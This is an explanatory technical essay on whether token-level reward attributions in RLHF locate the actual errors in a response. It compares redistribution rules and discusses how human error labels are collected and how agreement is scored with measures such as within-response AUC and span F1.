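# Checking whether token-level reward attributions find the errors in a response

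## What a token-level reward attribution claims

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model to make its answers match what people prefer. Developers first fine-tune the model on example answers. They then collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which answer a person preferred, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. In the final stage, the language model (called the policy) writes new answers, the reward model scores each one, and a training algorithm makes the policy more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. A penalty keeps the policy from moving too far from a frozen earlier version, the reference model.

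The policy writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but the reward model gives the whole response a single score. Reward models are usually trained with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. The loss has no term for tokens in the middle of a response.

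This makes it hard to assign credit to individual tokens. A 300-token response with one wrong date gets one score, and training has to use that score to adjust 300 separate choices. *RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with the question of whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse. The response opens with "Yes" and then restates the question as a sentence. The reward model scores it 0.8. Ordinary RLHF assigns the whole 0.8 to the token that marks the end of the response and zero to "Yes", even though "Yes" determines the answer.

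The training algorithm converts reward into an advantage for each token, a number that multiplies the token's update. A positive advantage makes the token more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains an extra network to predict the final reward from each partial response, then computes advantages from the gap between prediction and outcome. It also limits how far one update can move the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to the same prompt instead of training an extra network. It gives every token in a response the same advantage, which is the response's reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

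A token-level attribution assigns each token a number, which is its share of the response's score. A redistribution rule is the procedure that turns the score into these numbers, and researchers have proposed quite different ones.

### How the main rules divide a score

A reward model can score a response that stops early, and Li and colleagues use these prefix scores to assign a reward to each token. A token receives the score of the prefix that ends with it, minus the score of the prefix just before it. Suppose the prompt alone scores 0.2 and the four successive prefixes of a four-token response score 0.5, 0.4, −0.3 and 0.1. The tokens then receive +0.3, −0.1, −0.7 and +0.4. When these are added, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving the final score minus the prompt's score, or 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1. The prompt's score is the same for every response to that prompt, so subtracting it cannot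 change which policy is best.

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the reward model's attention weights. These set how much each token counts when the model combines information from all the tokens to compute its score. The paper's method, ABC, takes the weights from the last layer, rescales them to sum to one over the response, and multiplies each by the final score. Attention weights are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the final score. In the worked example, the final score is +0.1. If the third token had half the attention weight, it would receive +0.05, the largest reward of the four tokens, whereas the prefix rule gave it −0.7.

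Another option is to measure how the score changes when a token is removed. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, define a token's influence as the drop in reward when a padding token replaces it, and they use a gradient to estimate this for all tokens at once. They start from a process reward model, which scores each reasoning step instead of the whole response. Within a step, they use only the size of each influence and ignore its sign, so a token that sharply lowered a good step's score earns an especially large reward. When they kept the sign, the trained policy was somewhat weaker.

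*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, treating pieces of the response as players. It scores the text with different pieces blanked out, then gives each piece its average contribution over all the orders in which the pieces could be added. For example, a two-sentence response might score 1.0, with the first sentence alone scoring 0.6 and the second alone 0.2. The first sentence raises the score by 0.6 if it is added first and by 0.8 if it is added second, so its share is 0.7. The second sentence gets 0.3. The number of combinations doubles with every extra piece, so Cao and colleagues use phrases or sentences as the pieces when responses are long, and approximate the Shapley values.

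Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) showed that the trained policy still implies a reward for each token, which is a constant times the logarithm of the token's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the reference model. A token that training made less likely gets a negative reward. To illustrate this, they took a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer, changed a salary of 38k to 250k and an entry-level position to a management one, and coloured every token by its implied reward. The altered words stood out, while the rest barely changed.

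That is one hand-made example, with no count to support it. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a less favorable example, in which DPO assigns nearly uniform rewards across the tokens of a response pair, although several wrong tokens do score lower. Paraphrases may also cause problems. According to *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), implicit rewards of this kind depend on the specific tokens as well as on the network's internal representation of them, and training can lower the reward of a response that means the same as a preferred one but shares few words with it.

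### Is the third token wrong?

Anyone shown +0.3, −0.1, −0.7 and +0.4 will point at the third token. What entitles them to call it the error?

The −0.7 is only a difference between two prefix scores, and ordinary reward-model training does not constrain prefix scores. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model fitted only to full responses can assign any value to partial ones. In their extreme case, every partial response scores zero and the full response gets its true score. Such a model fits the preference data as well as any other, but the prefix rule would attribute the entire score to the final token.

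Real reward models are only somewhat less extreme. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained ordinary reward models on seven base models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and had each pick the better of two responses. They were right 84% to 94% of the time on full responses, but only 48% to 60% of the time on the first halves, where guessing gives 50%. The test compares halves of two different responses, so it does not measure credit between neighbouring tokens of one response. Still, it gives little reason to trust the difference between the scores of two partial responses.

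To fix this, Nikulkov trains each prefix score to equal the expected final score given the text so far. With the largest base model, this raised accuracy on half-responses to 88.9%. In a small demonstration, a response that should list the first ten Fibonacci numbers has 10 in place of 8. The retrained model's score falls sharply at the 10 and partly recovers over the later, correct numbers, much like the −0.7 and +0.4 above, while the ordinary model's scores are noise. Nikulkov warns that even the retrained model's prefix score captures the expected outcome after continuation, "not intrinsic prefix quality".

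The same four numbers could belong to three different responses. If the response is "It is Sydney." to a question about the capital of Australia, the third token is the mistake. If it is "It is not poisonous", the meaning is clear only at the fourth word, and the score falls and recovers while the sentence is incomplete. If it is "That is wrong." in reply to a student whose proof is wrong, the third token is correct.

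### Three claims in one number

A low attribution on a token can be read as a claim about the text, the reward model, or what the policy would have gone on to write, and each claim needs its own evidence.

**Error agreement** is the degree to which low attributions coincide with error spans. An error span is the smallest stretch of text that an annotator or a program, independently of the reward model, marks as wrong. A low attribution on "It is Sydney." therefore counts as agreement, while one on "That is wrong." does not. An example in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) suggests that near misses, where the attribution picks out a word beside the error, are common enough to matter. A response there lists tropical rainforest precipitation as "Tap water", and the method raises the weight on "water", which increases the suppression of that word, even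 though "Tap" is the word that makes the phrase wrong.

**Faithfulness to the reward model** is how well an attribution predicts the change in the reward model's score when someone changes the token. An attribution can be faithful even when the reward model is faulty. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes one such fault: if many of the preferred answers in the training data share a polite tone, the model may give politeness more weight everywhere, even where it is irrelevant. Suppose this is why "wrong" got −0.7, and softening the verdict brings the score back up. The attribution is then faithful, even though the sentence it points to is correct.

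Conversely, an attribution can have error agreement without faithfulness. Suppose a history answer gives the wrong year, the prefix score drops at the year, and an annotator marks the same token. But correcting the year in the finished answer doesn't change the final score, because the reward model was responding to length and layout.

**Outcome effect** is the change in the probability of a good final response when someone replaces a token and the policy continues from there. For example, a policy might decide in its first line to round every intermediate result to a whole number, which makes the total wrong ten lines later. The first line looks harmless, so the annotator marks the total. If replacing the first line and letting the policy continue usually corrects the answer, an attribution that assigns the error to the rounding is right about the outcome effect but will score poorly against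 the annotator's label. A policy may also write that 17 × 6 is 112 and correct it to 102 in the next line. The 112 is an error span, but replacing it barely changes the probability of a correct final answer.

The rounding case also separates outcome effect from faithfulness. Editing the first line of a finished response leaves the other lines unchanged, including the wrong total, so the reward model's score may hardly move. To see how the error affected the later lines, one has to regenerate them after the edit. Cao and colleagues face the same choice when they decide what to put in place of a missing piece. They write that one would ideally hold the present pieces fixed and sample the rest from the current policy, but in practice they fill the gaps with blanks. Using blanks gives evidence about faithfulness, whereas sampling would give evidence about outcome effect, as scored by the reward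 model.

Papers in this area tend to define one claim and then discuss another. Wu and colleagues define a token's influence by a replacement inside the reward model, which is a claim about faithfulness to that model, but they then describe the heaviest penalties as falling on the "culprit" tokens of an erroneous step. That may be true of a good process reward model, but it does not follow from the definition.

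### Why the right total is no test

Most of these methods come with a guarantee about the total reward, which readers can easily mistake for a guarantee about which tokens receive it. The table applies four rules to the worked example. The attention row assumes weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2.

| Rule | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix differences | +0.3 | −0.1 | −0.7 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
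| Attention | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.05 | +0.02 | +0.1 |
| Equal split | +0.025 | +0.025 | +0.025 | +0.025 | +0.1 |
| Everything at the end | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

Each row's total is correct by that row's rule (the prefix total is lower by the prompt's 0.2), but the third token scores lowest of the four in one row and highest in another.

Token rewards can be changed using any function Φ of the text so far, by adding to each token's reward the value of Φ after the token minus its value before. Over a whole response, these additions cancel except for the values of Φ at the start and end. A classic result in reinforcement learning is that this leaves the best policy unchanged, and Rafailov and colleagues show that it also leaves the predicted preferences between responses unchanged. Chan and colleagues and Li and colleagues both rely on this result to argue that their rules are safe. But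 it holds for every Φ, however arbitrary. Li and colleagues note in an appendix that any other redistributed reward could replace their prefix differences, provided that the sum stays equivalent to the original reward. Preference data cannot be used to choose between the candidates either, since they all predict the same preferences.

Some recent methods build the constraint into the weights. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) splits the score among sentences using non-negative shares that sum to one, then divides it further among tokens. In *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026), the weights average one over each response, so the total credit stays the same and only its placement changes. Building in the constraint is a sensible precaution against inflating the reward, but it is not evidence that the credit is on the right tokens, because the same weights shuffled at random within the response would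 also meet the constraint.

Token rewards can add up exactly to a response's total even as the tokens with the largest rewards change during training. DPO's implied rewards are an example. By construction, they sum to the log-probability ratio of the whole response at every stage of training, without a separate normalization step. *Se-DPO* (2026) reports that the top 20% of tokens by implied reward at earlier checkpoints overlaps only partly with the top 20% at the end of training.

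Li and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check their redistributed rewards directly because there is no token-level ground truth, so they used a human questionnaire instead. They are probably right that no ground truth exists for a token's "true share" of a score. The narrower claims are easier to check. People can mark the errors in a response, edit a token and rescore the text, or replace a token and have the policy regenerate the rest.

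## Collecting human labels of where a response goes wrong

To test error agreement, researchers need responses in which people have marked the mistakes without seeing any attribution. They pick the responses, write down what counts as an error and how much text to mark, and have several people mark the same responses separately. They then measure how much the annotators agree and convert the marks from characters to tokens. Choices at each step change an attribution's score.

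### Choosing the responses

The responses should come from the policy in training, at about the stage where the attributions will be used, because different models make different mistakes. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector, TokenHD, on solutions written by one model, GPT-4o-mini, to give each token a probability of being wrong. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of flagged tokens that are wrong with the share of wrong tokens that are flagged. The largest version scored 64.6 out of 100 on new maths solutions by GPT-4o-mini, but only 41.4 on Gemini 2.0 Flash's solutions to the same benchmark. An attribution computed from a reward model might transfer better or worse than a trained detector, and you couldn't tell which from labels on another model's responses alone.

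Only a small share of tokens may be wrong even when responses with errors are common. In *BALTO*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter model answer each financial question eight times from supplied documents. Unsupported tokens made up 2.77% of a response on average, with a median of 1.87%, yet 94.7% of the groups of eight contained at least one response with an error. At the average rate, a hundred 300-token responses would contain about 830 wrong tokens. Many of those will be adjacent tokens in the same error, so the number of independent errors is much smaller.

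The sample also needs some correct responses, because every attribution gives some token the lowest score, whether or not the response contains an error. Min and colleagues score error-free solutions separately, by the share of tokens that the detector leaves unflagged. But their test set has no category for solutions with a wrong final answer where the labelling models found no error, and they remove such solutions from the training data. Leaving them out is reasonable when building a detector, but in a test of attributions it would discard the mistakes that are hardest to locate.

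### Writing the marking rules

Min and colleagues publish a rubric of five rules, which annotators apply in order. Condensed, it comes to this:

1. Mark a wrong operation or result, an invalid inference, a claim that neither the problem nor standard knowledge supports, or a wrong intermediate conclusion that carries an error forward.
2. Mark the smallest continuous stretch that contains the error. If the error is one symbol or number, mark the smallest clause or equation in which it makes sense.
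3. Mark distinct errors separately, even when they are related. If one error causes another, mark both.
4. Leave a correct solution unmarked, however clumsy or wordy it is.
5. Leave redundant but valid steps unmarked. If a step follows from an earlier wrong assumption, mark the assumption, and mark the later step only if it adds an error of its own.

Rules 3 and 5 can conflict. For example, a solution might say 17 × 6 = 112 and then 112 + 8 = 120. The addition is correct, but its result is wrong because of the multiplication. An annotator would mark both equations under rule 3 but only the multiplication under rule 5. The rubric's later rules are meant to settle ambiguous cases, so rule 5 probably takes precedence, but two careful annotators could disagree.

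The choice favours some redistribution rules over others. With a good reward model, the prefix score falls at 112 and can fall little further at 120, so the prefix-difference rule finds every labelled error under rule 5 but misses half of them under rule 3. The simplest solution is to have annotators mark both equations and record which error led to the other. Researchers can then score the attributions under either rule.

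"Smallest stretch" also needs an example or two. For the false claim that "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024", *BALTO* penalizes only "11.4%", and it penalizes the whole claim only when the faulty part can't be isolated. Min and colleagues instead prompted their labelling models to keep each extract complete and not to extract only symbols or formulas. The same error could easily cover three times as many tokens under the second approach as under the first.

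Some faults, such as omissions, have no location in the response. In *TEXT2GRAD*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to critique each response and then list the good and poor spans that the critique supports. In their example, a summary is criticized for leaving out the writer's worry that a manuscript may be rejected, but the poor spans are "first time author" and "finding a good editor". The missing statement has no tokens to mark, so nearby text was marked instead. Annotators need a separate box for omissions and for faults of tone or structure, and the token-level test should leave those cases out. It is also worth requiring human annotators to give a written reason for each span, as Wang and colleagues do with GPT-4o, because reasons make disagreements much easier to settle.

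### Marking errors and approving a display

Once the rules are set, several people mark each response independently. They see the prompt, the response and any reference answer, but not the reward, the attribution or each other's marks.

Li and colleagues, who proposed the prefix-difference rule in *RED*, asked people to rate the attributions instead of labeling each token. Their responses can exceed 1,000 tokens, which they judged too long for people to label token by token. They gave 20 annotators ten questions each, and each question showed a prompt, a response and the reward of each token. Annotators were told to look only at the most important words and judge whether the rewards reflected the significance of the text, choosing "Reasonable" or "Not Reasonable". They rated 97% of the attributions reasonable, and Li and colleagues concluded that the method is effective.

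That is about 194 of 200 verdicts. If all 20 people saw the same ten items, which the description doesn't rule out, the figure is based on ten responses. The questionnaire was about importance, so a large positive reward on the "Yes" of a correct answer counts in the method's favour, although it doesn't show whether the method finds errors.

The bigger weakness is that the annotators started from the attribution. If they had marked the errors without seeing it, their marks could have contradicted it. Instead, they only had to find it plausible, and people are good at finding reasons. For example, a reader who sees −0.7 on the last word of "That is wrong." may well decide that the score makes sense because the word is negative. Readers can also overlook errors that the attribution missed, because a display that highlights one of three mistakes looks reasonable to anyone who hasn't searched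 for the other two.

A decoy condition would make the 97% interpretable. The researcher shuffles the token rewards among the positions of the same response and mixes these displays with the real ones without telling the annotators. The 97% would mean very little if annotators also approved 90% of the shuffled displays, but a lot if they approved only 30%. Li and colleagues report no such condition. A naive shuffle may be too easy to spot, since it puts large rewards on commas and articles, so a harder decoy would move rewards only among content words or display a rival rule's attributions. Even a clear win over decoys would show only that people can tell real attributions from scrambled ones, not that the token with the lowest reward is the mistake.

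The TokenHD labels have a milder form of this problem. GPT-5 and o3 produced the spans that serve as ground truth for maths and science. Human raters, assisted by Gemini 3.1 Pro, then scored the spans from 1 to 5 on whether they contain real errors and whether they cover the major ones. The average scores were 4.63 for maths and science and 4.55 for code. Asking about coverage is better than asking for a yes-or-no verdict, but the raters still started from existing marks.

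Min and colleagues also ran a more informative test of whether the spans are in the right place, in which they asked GPT-4o-mini to redo maths problems it had got wrong. On the first try, it fixed 8.5% of them when told only that its answer was incorrect, 14.4% with the ground-truth spans highlighted, and 8.9% with highlights on whole paragraphs that the detector suspected. After three tries, it had fixed 16.9% without any location and 20.3% with the true spans, a smaller gap than on the first try. The labels therefore carry some information about where the errors are, though this model could not do much with it.

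### How far annotators agree

Percentage agreement is a poor measure here because most tokens are fine. Two annotators who each mark 2.77% of the tokens, with no overlap, still agree on about 94% of all tokens. A better measure treats one annotator's marks as predictions and another's as the truth, then computes the same score that will be used for the attribution. If two careful annotators score 70 against each other, an attribution that scores 60 against either of them is doing well, and a score of 90 is a reason to check for a data leak.

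In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured agreement on a narrower task, finding the first wrong token, and used language models as the annotators. They gave failed responses from small Qwen3 models, with the tokens numbered, to four larger models (GPT-5.2, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2-Thinking), and each marked the token where the response first goes wrong. People then checked the cases where at least two of the four agreed. The table gives the results for three benchmarks, with approval rates for exact agreement and for agreement within three tokens.

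| Benchmark | Chance | Two or more agree exactly | Two or more agree within 3 tokens | People approve (exact) | People approve (within 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvalPlus (code) | 7.1% | 57.4% | 86.7% | 80.0% | 97.3% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 7.7% | 74.3% | 89.2% | 96.4% | 90.1% |
| MATH | 1.2% | 56.0% | 88.0% | 78.6% | 86.4% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that the procedure is reliable, and it probably is for picking out clear cases. But its measure of agreement is lenient, because only one of the six possible pairs among the four models has to match. The paper gives one chance figure per benchmark but doesn't say which tolerance it applies to. If it applies to exact matches, chance agreement within three tokens could be up to seven times higher, which is around half for EvalPlus and IFEval but under a tenth for MATH. The approval rates come from people who saw the models'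 proposal first. Multiplying the last two relevant columns for MATH, 88.0% by 86.4%, suggests that two models and a person accept a position, within three tokens, for about 76% of the failures.

Tan and colleagues excluded 43.3% of the code failures because they could not identify a first wrong token, compared with 6.7% for MATH and none for IFEval. A program can fail because its whole approach is wrong or because it lacks a check for empty input, and in those cases no token is clearly the first mistake. Anyone who builds a test set for attributions should report how many responses they excluded for this reason.

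The TokenHD results allow a rough estimate of how closely two models agree on whole error spans. On Math-500, a set of 500 maths problems, GPT-5's marks score 86.7 against the pooled labels and o3's score 82.0, even though each model supplied half of the pool. A token counts as wrong only if its average label is above 0.5, so if each model marked each solution once, only tokens marked by both counted. The two scores then imply that for every 100 tokens both models marked, GPT-5 marked about 131 in all and o3 about 144. Scored against each other, they would reach 2 × 100 / (131 + 144), or about 73. Repeated marking or averaging over solutions would change that number somewhat, but the detector's 64.6 looks better against 73 than against 100.

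Pooled labels can be more consistent than any one annotator's, so agreement between individuals is not a strict upper limit. Min and colleagues trained TokenHD on the combined marks of four cheaper models, and on Math-500 it outscored three of the four. The method of combining marks also matters. With equal weights, the four models' pooled marks scored 60.2 against the ground truth, and dropping the two weakest raised this to 70.0. With weights fitted on a small validation set, all four together reached 78.2. I expect that an unreliable human annotator with an equal vote would likewise make the labels worse, and that a small set of expert-marked responses would show whose marks deserve more weight.

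### Edits and translation errors as labels

Researchers can ask people to fix a response with as few changes as possible, rather than mark where it is wrong, and treat the changed words as the errors. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proposed this for training a token-level reward model in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*. Their abstract mentions annotators, but the language model Claude 2 made the edits in the experiments, so the results don't show how people would have edited.

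Their own example shows how labels taken from an editor's changes can mark a correct sentence as an error. The response names the three most abundant elements in the Earth's crust as oxygen, silicon and iron, and the editor changes iron to aluminum. A later sentence correctly says that iron contributes to the Earth's magnetic field and core composition, but the editor rewrote it to be about aluminum because it no longer fit. The labels are also ambiguous because most mistakes can be fixed in more than one way. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" becomes true if the editor changes "Sydney" to "Canberra" or "capital" to "largest city". An omission shows up as an insertion, which has no counterpart in the original tokens.

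Xu and colleagues define the changed part by comparing the two responses position by position. Taken literally, this would make almost everything after one inserted word count as changed, so anyone using edits as labels should align the two texts first. In the training results, nearly all the gain over ordinary PPO came with the edited data rather than with token-level rewards. Ordinary PPO won 46.5% of comparisons with a reference model, PPO with a whole-response reward model trained on the edited data won 51.2%, and the version with token-level rewards won 51.6%, each with an error of 1.8 points.

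Machine translation researchers have marked errors for longer and on a larger scale. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), an annotator compares a translation with its source, marks each wrong span, and assigns it a category such as accuracy, fluency, terminology or style, each of which has subtypes. A researcher whose reward model judges translations can test its attributions against existing MQM labels without recruiting annotators, though most of the translations will come from systems other than the policy being trained.

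MQM spans are hard to reproduce. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric-as-Experts* that a sentence often has several acceptable translations, which makes it hard to tell a legitimate variant from a mistake. They built a system that picks the relevant error categories for each sentence before a language model looks for errors. On Chinese-to-English translations from a 2023 benchmark, their best version found close to 70% of the words inside annotated errors but had an F1 of only 33.8, so nearly four in five of the words it flagged were ones the annotators had not marked. Some of these are surely false alarms. Others may be matters of taste or real errors that the annotators let pass, and only a second set of human annotations on the same sentences could tell these cases apart.

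Xu and colleagues also found that showing the model more error subtypes made it catch more errors but raise more false alarms. People may react to a long checklist in the same way, which is a good reason to try out the marking rules on a few dozen responses before paying for the rest.

### From characters to tokens

Annotators mark characters, but attributions are assigned to tokens, so the marks have to be converted into token labels. Min and colleagues label a token as wrong if its text shares at least one character with a marked span. This rule is simple and covers every marked character, but it widens the marks slightly. If a tokenizer joins a closing bracket and a full stop into one token and the annotator marks only the bracket, the full stop counts as wrong too. Annotation software can limit this by snapping each mark to whole words and numbers.

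Storing each mark as a start and end position in the original text is safest. The labelling models in the TokenHD work instead quoted the passage containing the error, and on average only 64.3% of their quotations matched the response exactly, ranging from 26.6% for the weakest model to 95.7% for GPT-4.1. Min and colleagues had another model repair the quotations in up to three rounds, which raised the average to 98.1%. They checked that each repaired quotation occurs somewhere in the response. If a solution contains "x = 12" twice and only the second is wrong, this check doesn't establish which one the quotation refers to, whereas a character position does.

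Storing the labels as positions in the text also helps when the reward model and the policy use different tokenizers, because positions can be converted to either model's tokens. Attribution scores apply to the reward model's tokens, while training adjusts the probabilities of the policy's tokens.

Overlapping spans also need a rule. In *BALTO*, a token that falls in both a supported claim and the faulty part of an unsupported one counts as wrong. The correct words inside a false claim, such as "total revenue declined by" in the example above, are neutral, as is text that makes no checkable claim. Someone scoring an attribution has to decide whether to count neutral tokens as right or exclude them. Excluding them penalizes an attribution less for marking words just beside the error. Each token's label should also include the number of the span it came from. Otherwise, a 20-token faulty clause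 counts twenty times as much as a one-token wrong date, even though each is one mistake.

### Scoring step-level models on token labels

Token labels can also test process reward models, which score whole steps. Min and colleagues did this with two models from the Qwen2.5-Math family. They gave every token in a step the step's score and computed F1 against the GPT-5 and o3 labels.

| Model | Math-500 | Olympiad maths | GPQA (science) | Olympiad physics | FinQA (finance) |
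|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process reward model, 7 billion parameters | 26.3 | 18.4 | 5.2 | 8.3 | 8.4 |
| Process reward model, 72 billion | 34.6 | 21.6 | 8.1 | 13.8 | 13.7 |
| TokenHD, 8 billion | 64.6 | 68.5 | 65.5 | 65.9 | 64.4 |

The token-level detector outscores a model nine times its size by 30 to 57 points. Min and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. A process reward model may give a step a middling score when most of the step looks plausible, and it can't locate an error more precisely than the step that contains it.

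The second reason explains a lot by itself. If a step has 40 tokens and the annotator marked eight, a process reward model that always flags the right step will find all the wrong tokens, but only a fifth of the tokens it flags will be wrong. Its F1 would be 33, and the larger model scored about that on Math-500. TokenHD had a further advantage because the models that labelled its training data used the same prompt as GPT-5 and o3, so it could learn how long a typical mark is. The low scores on science and finance are harder to explain away. The process reward models were built for maths, but TokenHD was also trained only on maths, and its score held up.

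Some methods, such as Wu and colleagues', start from a process reward model and divide each step's score among its tokens. If such a method scores poorly at the token level, the model may have flagged the wrong step, or the rule for dividing the score may have picked the wrong token within the right step. The same human marks can separate these two errors. To test the model, evaluators can count a step as wrong if it contains any marked token and score the model on steps. To test the rule, they can take only the steps the model flagged correctly and check whether the token with the lowest attribution falls inside the marked span.

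## Measuring agreement between token scores and labelled errors

Several measures can score how well token attributions agree with human labels. Suppose a failed response has six tokens with attributions of −0.5, −0.4, −0.6, −0.3, −0.7 and −0.2, and annotators marked the third and fourth tokens as one error. The table applies seven measures to this response and shows what random attributions would score on average. In the formulas, p is the share of tokens that are wrong, q the share flagged, n the length of the response and d the tolerance in tokens.

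| Measure | Question | Guessing, in general | Guessing, here | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token | Is the lowest-scoring token wrong? | p | 0.33 | 0 |
| Precision, lowest third | What share of the lowest-scoring tokens are wrong? | p | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Recall, lowest third | What share of the wrong tokens are among the lowest-scoring? | q | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Token F1, cut-off at −0.45 | How well do the tokens below the cut-off match the wrong ones? | 2pq / (p + q) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
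| Span F1 with partial credit, lowest third | How many separate errors do the flagged tokens hit, and how exactly? | No simple formula; simulate it | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Distance, within two tokens | Is the lowest-scoring token near the start of the first error? | About (2d + 1) / n | 0.83 | 1 |
| Within-response AUC | Do wrong tokens tend to score below right ones? | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The within-response AUC (area under the ROC curve) compares every wrong token with every right token in the same response. It is the fraction of these pairs in which the wrong token scores lower, with ties counted as half. Here the wrong token at −0.6 scores lower than three of the four right tokens, and the one at −0.3 scores lower than one, so the AUC is 4/8 = 0.50.

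Every token's credit affects training, so the best headline figure is probably one that uses all the tokens, such as within-response AUC. AUC ignores how far apart the scores are, though. *CoCA* (2026), which tests whether token scores pick out the words relevant to a grading criterion, compares the average score of the annotated tokens with that of the remaining tokens in the same response. In the example, both averages are −0.45.

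The distance measure needs the most care, because a wider tolerance makes guessing more successful. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes the largest fall in reward from one token to the next as the predicted error. With a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, the prediction was within one token of the true position in 65.8% of cases (chance was about 12%) and within seven tokens in 80.6% (chance was about 33%). A version that scored blocks of 15 tokens was within seven tokens in 86.1% of cases, but chance was about 56%, so the highest hit rate had the smallest gain over guessing.

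### Pooling tokens from different responses

If the evaluator adds a correct response of six tokens, each scored +0.3, and pools the tokens of both responses, there are 20 pairs of a wrong and a right token. The original eight pairs still contribute 4 to the numerator of the AUC. The 12 new pairs add 12, because both wrong tokens score below all six new tokens. The pooled AUC is 16/20 = 0.80, although the attribution is no better than before at showing where the failed response goes wrong.

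The whole gain comes from the failed response scoring lower overall, which the reward model's single score would also show. Suppose credit is uniform, so that every token of the failed response gets −0.45. The original eight pairs are then ties worth 4 in total, the other 12 are unchanged, and the pooled AUC is again 0.80.

Computing the AUC separately for each failed response and averaging the results removes this effect, which can be large. For example, the critic in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) separates wrong from right Sudoku cells well across all solutions, but only weakly within failed ones.

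Translation researchers have already adopted the practice of measuring agreement separately for each sentence. *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation* (Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition in which systems rated translated sentences and scored each word by how much it lowered the rating. Human annotators had rated the same sentences and highlighted the words that justified their ratings. The organizers computed the AUC for each sentence and then averaged the results, because word scores from different sentences may not be comparable.

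Their results also show that good sentence ratings don't guarantee good word scores. For Romanian–English, two entries and a baseline used the same sentence-rating model, whose ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with people's. The three systems derived word scores in different ways, and their AUCs for words in the translation were 0.63, 0.68 and 0.73. The system with the highest AUC also used a second model trained to detect differences in meaning. For Russian–German, the baseline's AUC was 0.40, worse than guessing, although its sentence ratings still had a correlation of 0.50 with people's. Similarly, a reward model that ranks responses well could give good attributions under one redistribution rule and poor ones under another.

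Work on unsupported claims found a similar result. In *SOPO*, Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on answers in which people had marked the text that the source documents don't support. The detector and a simpler fine-tuned baseline were almost equal at identifying which answers contained such text, with F1 scores of 84.8 and 84.7. The detector was better at locating the text, scoring 63.3 compared with the baseline's 58.7.

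### Counting errors instead of tokens

Token F1 gives more weight to longer errors, whereas span F1 counts each marked error once. To use span F1, the evaluator has to decide when a flagged span matches a marked one.

Requiring identical boundaries is usually too strict. In *DAMASHA* (2025), which separates human-written from AI-written passages, the best model had token scores of about 0.98 but a span score of 0.45, mostly because its boundaries were off by a few tokens. The span score rose to 0.82 when two spans counted as a match if their overlap covered at least half of their combined extent.

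Counting any overlap as a match is too lenient. In *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026) took the errors that four language models had flagged in translations and padded each one with characters on both sides. The padding made the flags less precise, yet F1 rose when a single shared character was enough for a match. Under exact matching, F1 dropped to almost zero after a little padding.

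Perrella and colleagues recommend giving partial credit for overlap. The evaluator pairs each flagged span with at most one marked error. A pair's precision is the share of the flagged span that lies inside the error, and its recall is the share of the error that the flagged span covers. Unpaired spans and errors score zero. The evaluator then averages precision over all flagged spans and recall over all marked errors. In the six-token example, the two lowest tokens, the third and the fifth, are separate flagged spans. The third lies inside the error and covers half of it, and the fifth lies outside it. Measured in tokens, precision is (1 + 0)/2 and recall is 1/2, so F1 is 0.50. It would be 0 under exact matching and 0.67 if any overlap counted as a full match.

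Partial credit reduces the incentive to widen spans but doesn't remove it. *Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026), an entry in a contest on Arabic translation errors, tested wider spans. They raised its result by 0.0090 under the contest's score, which counts overlapping characters, but by only 0.0019 under partial credit.

An attribution may single out one token in a clause that annotators marked as a whole, and overlap measures penalize that heavily. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, propose a measure that counts a flagged span as correct if it lies entirely inside a marked one. They compared each annotator's marks with everything the other annotators marked in the same text. The average score was 0.07 for exact matching, 0.57 for character overlap and 0.75 for their measure. But predictions that flagged a single character per error, covering 3.1% of the marked text, scored 1.00 on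 their measure. The measure is useful for checking whether a low-scoring token lies inside an error, as long as the evaluator also reports how much of the error the attribution covers.

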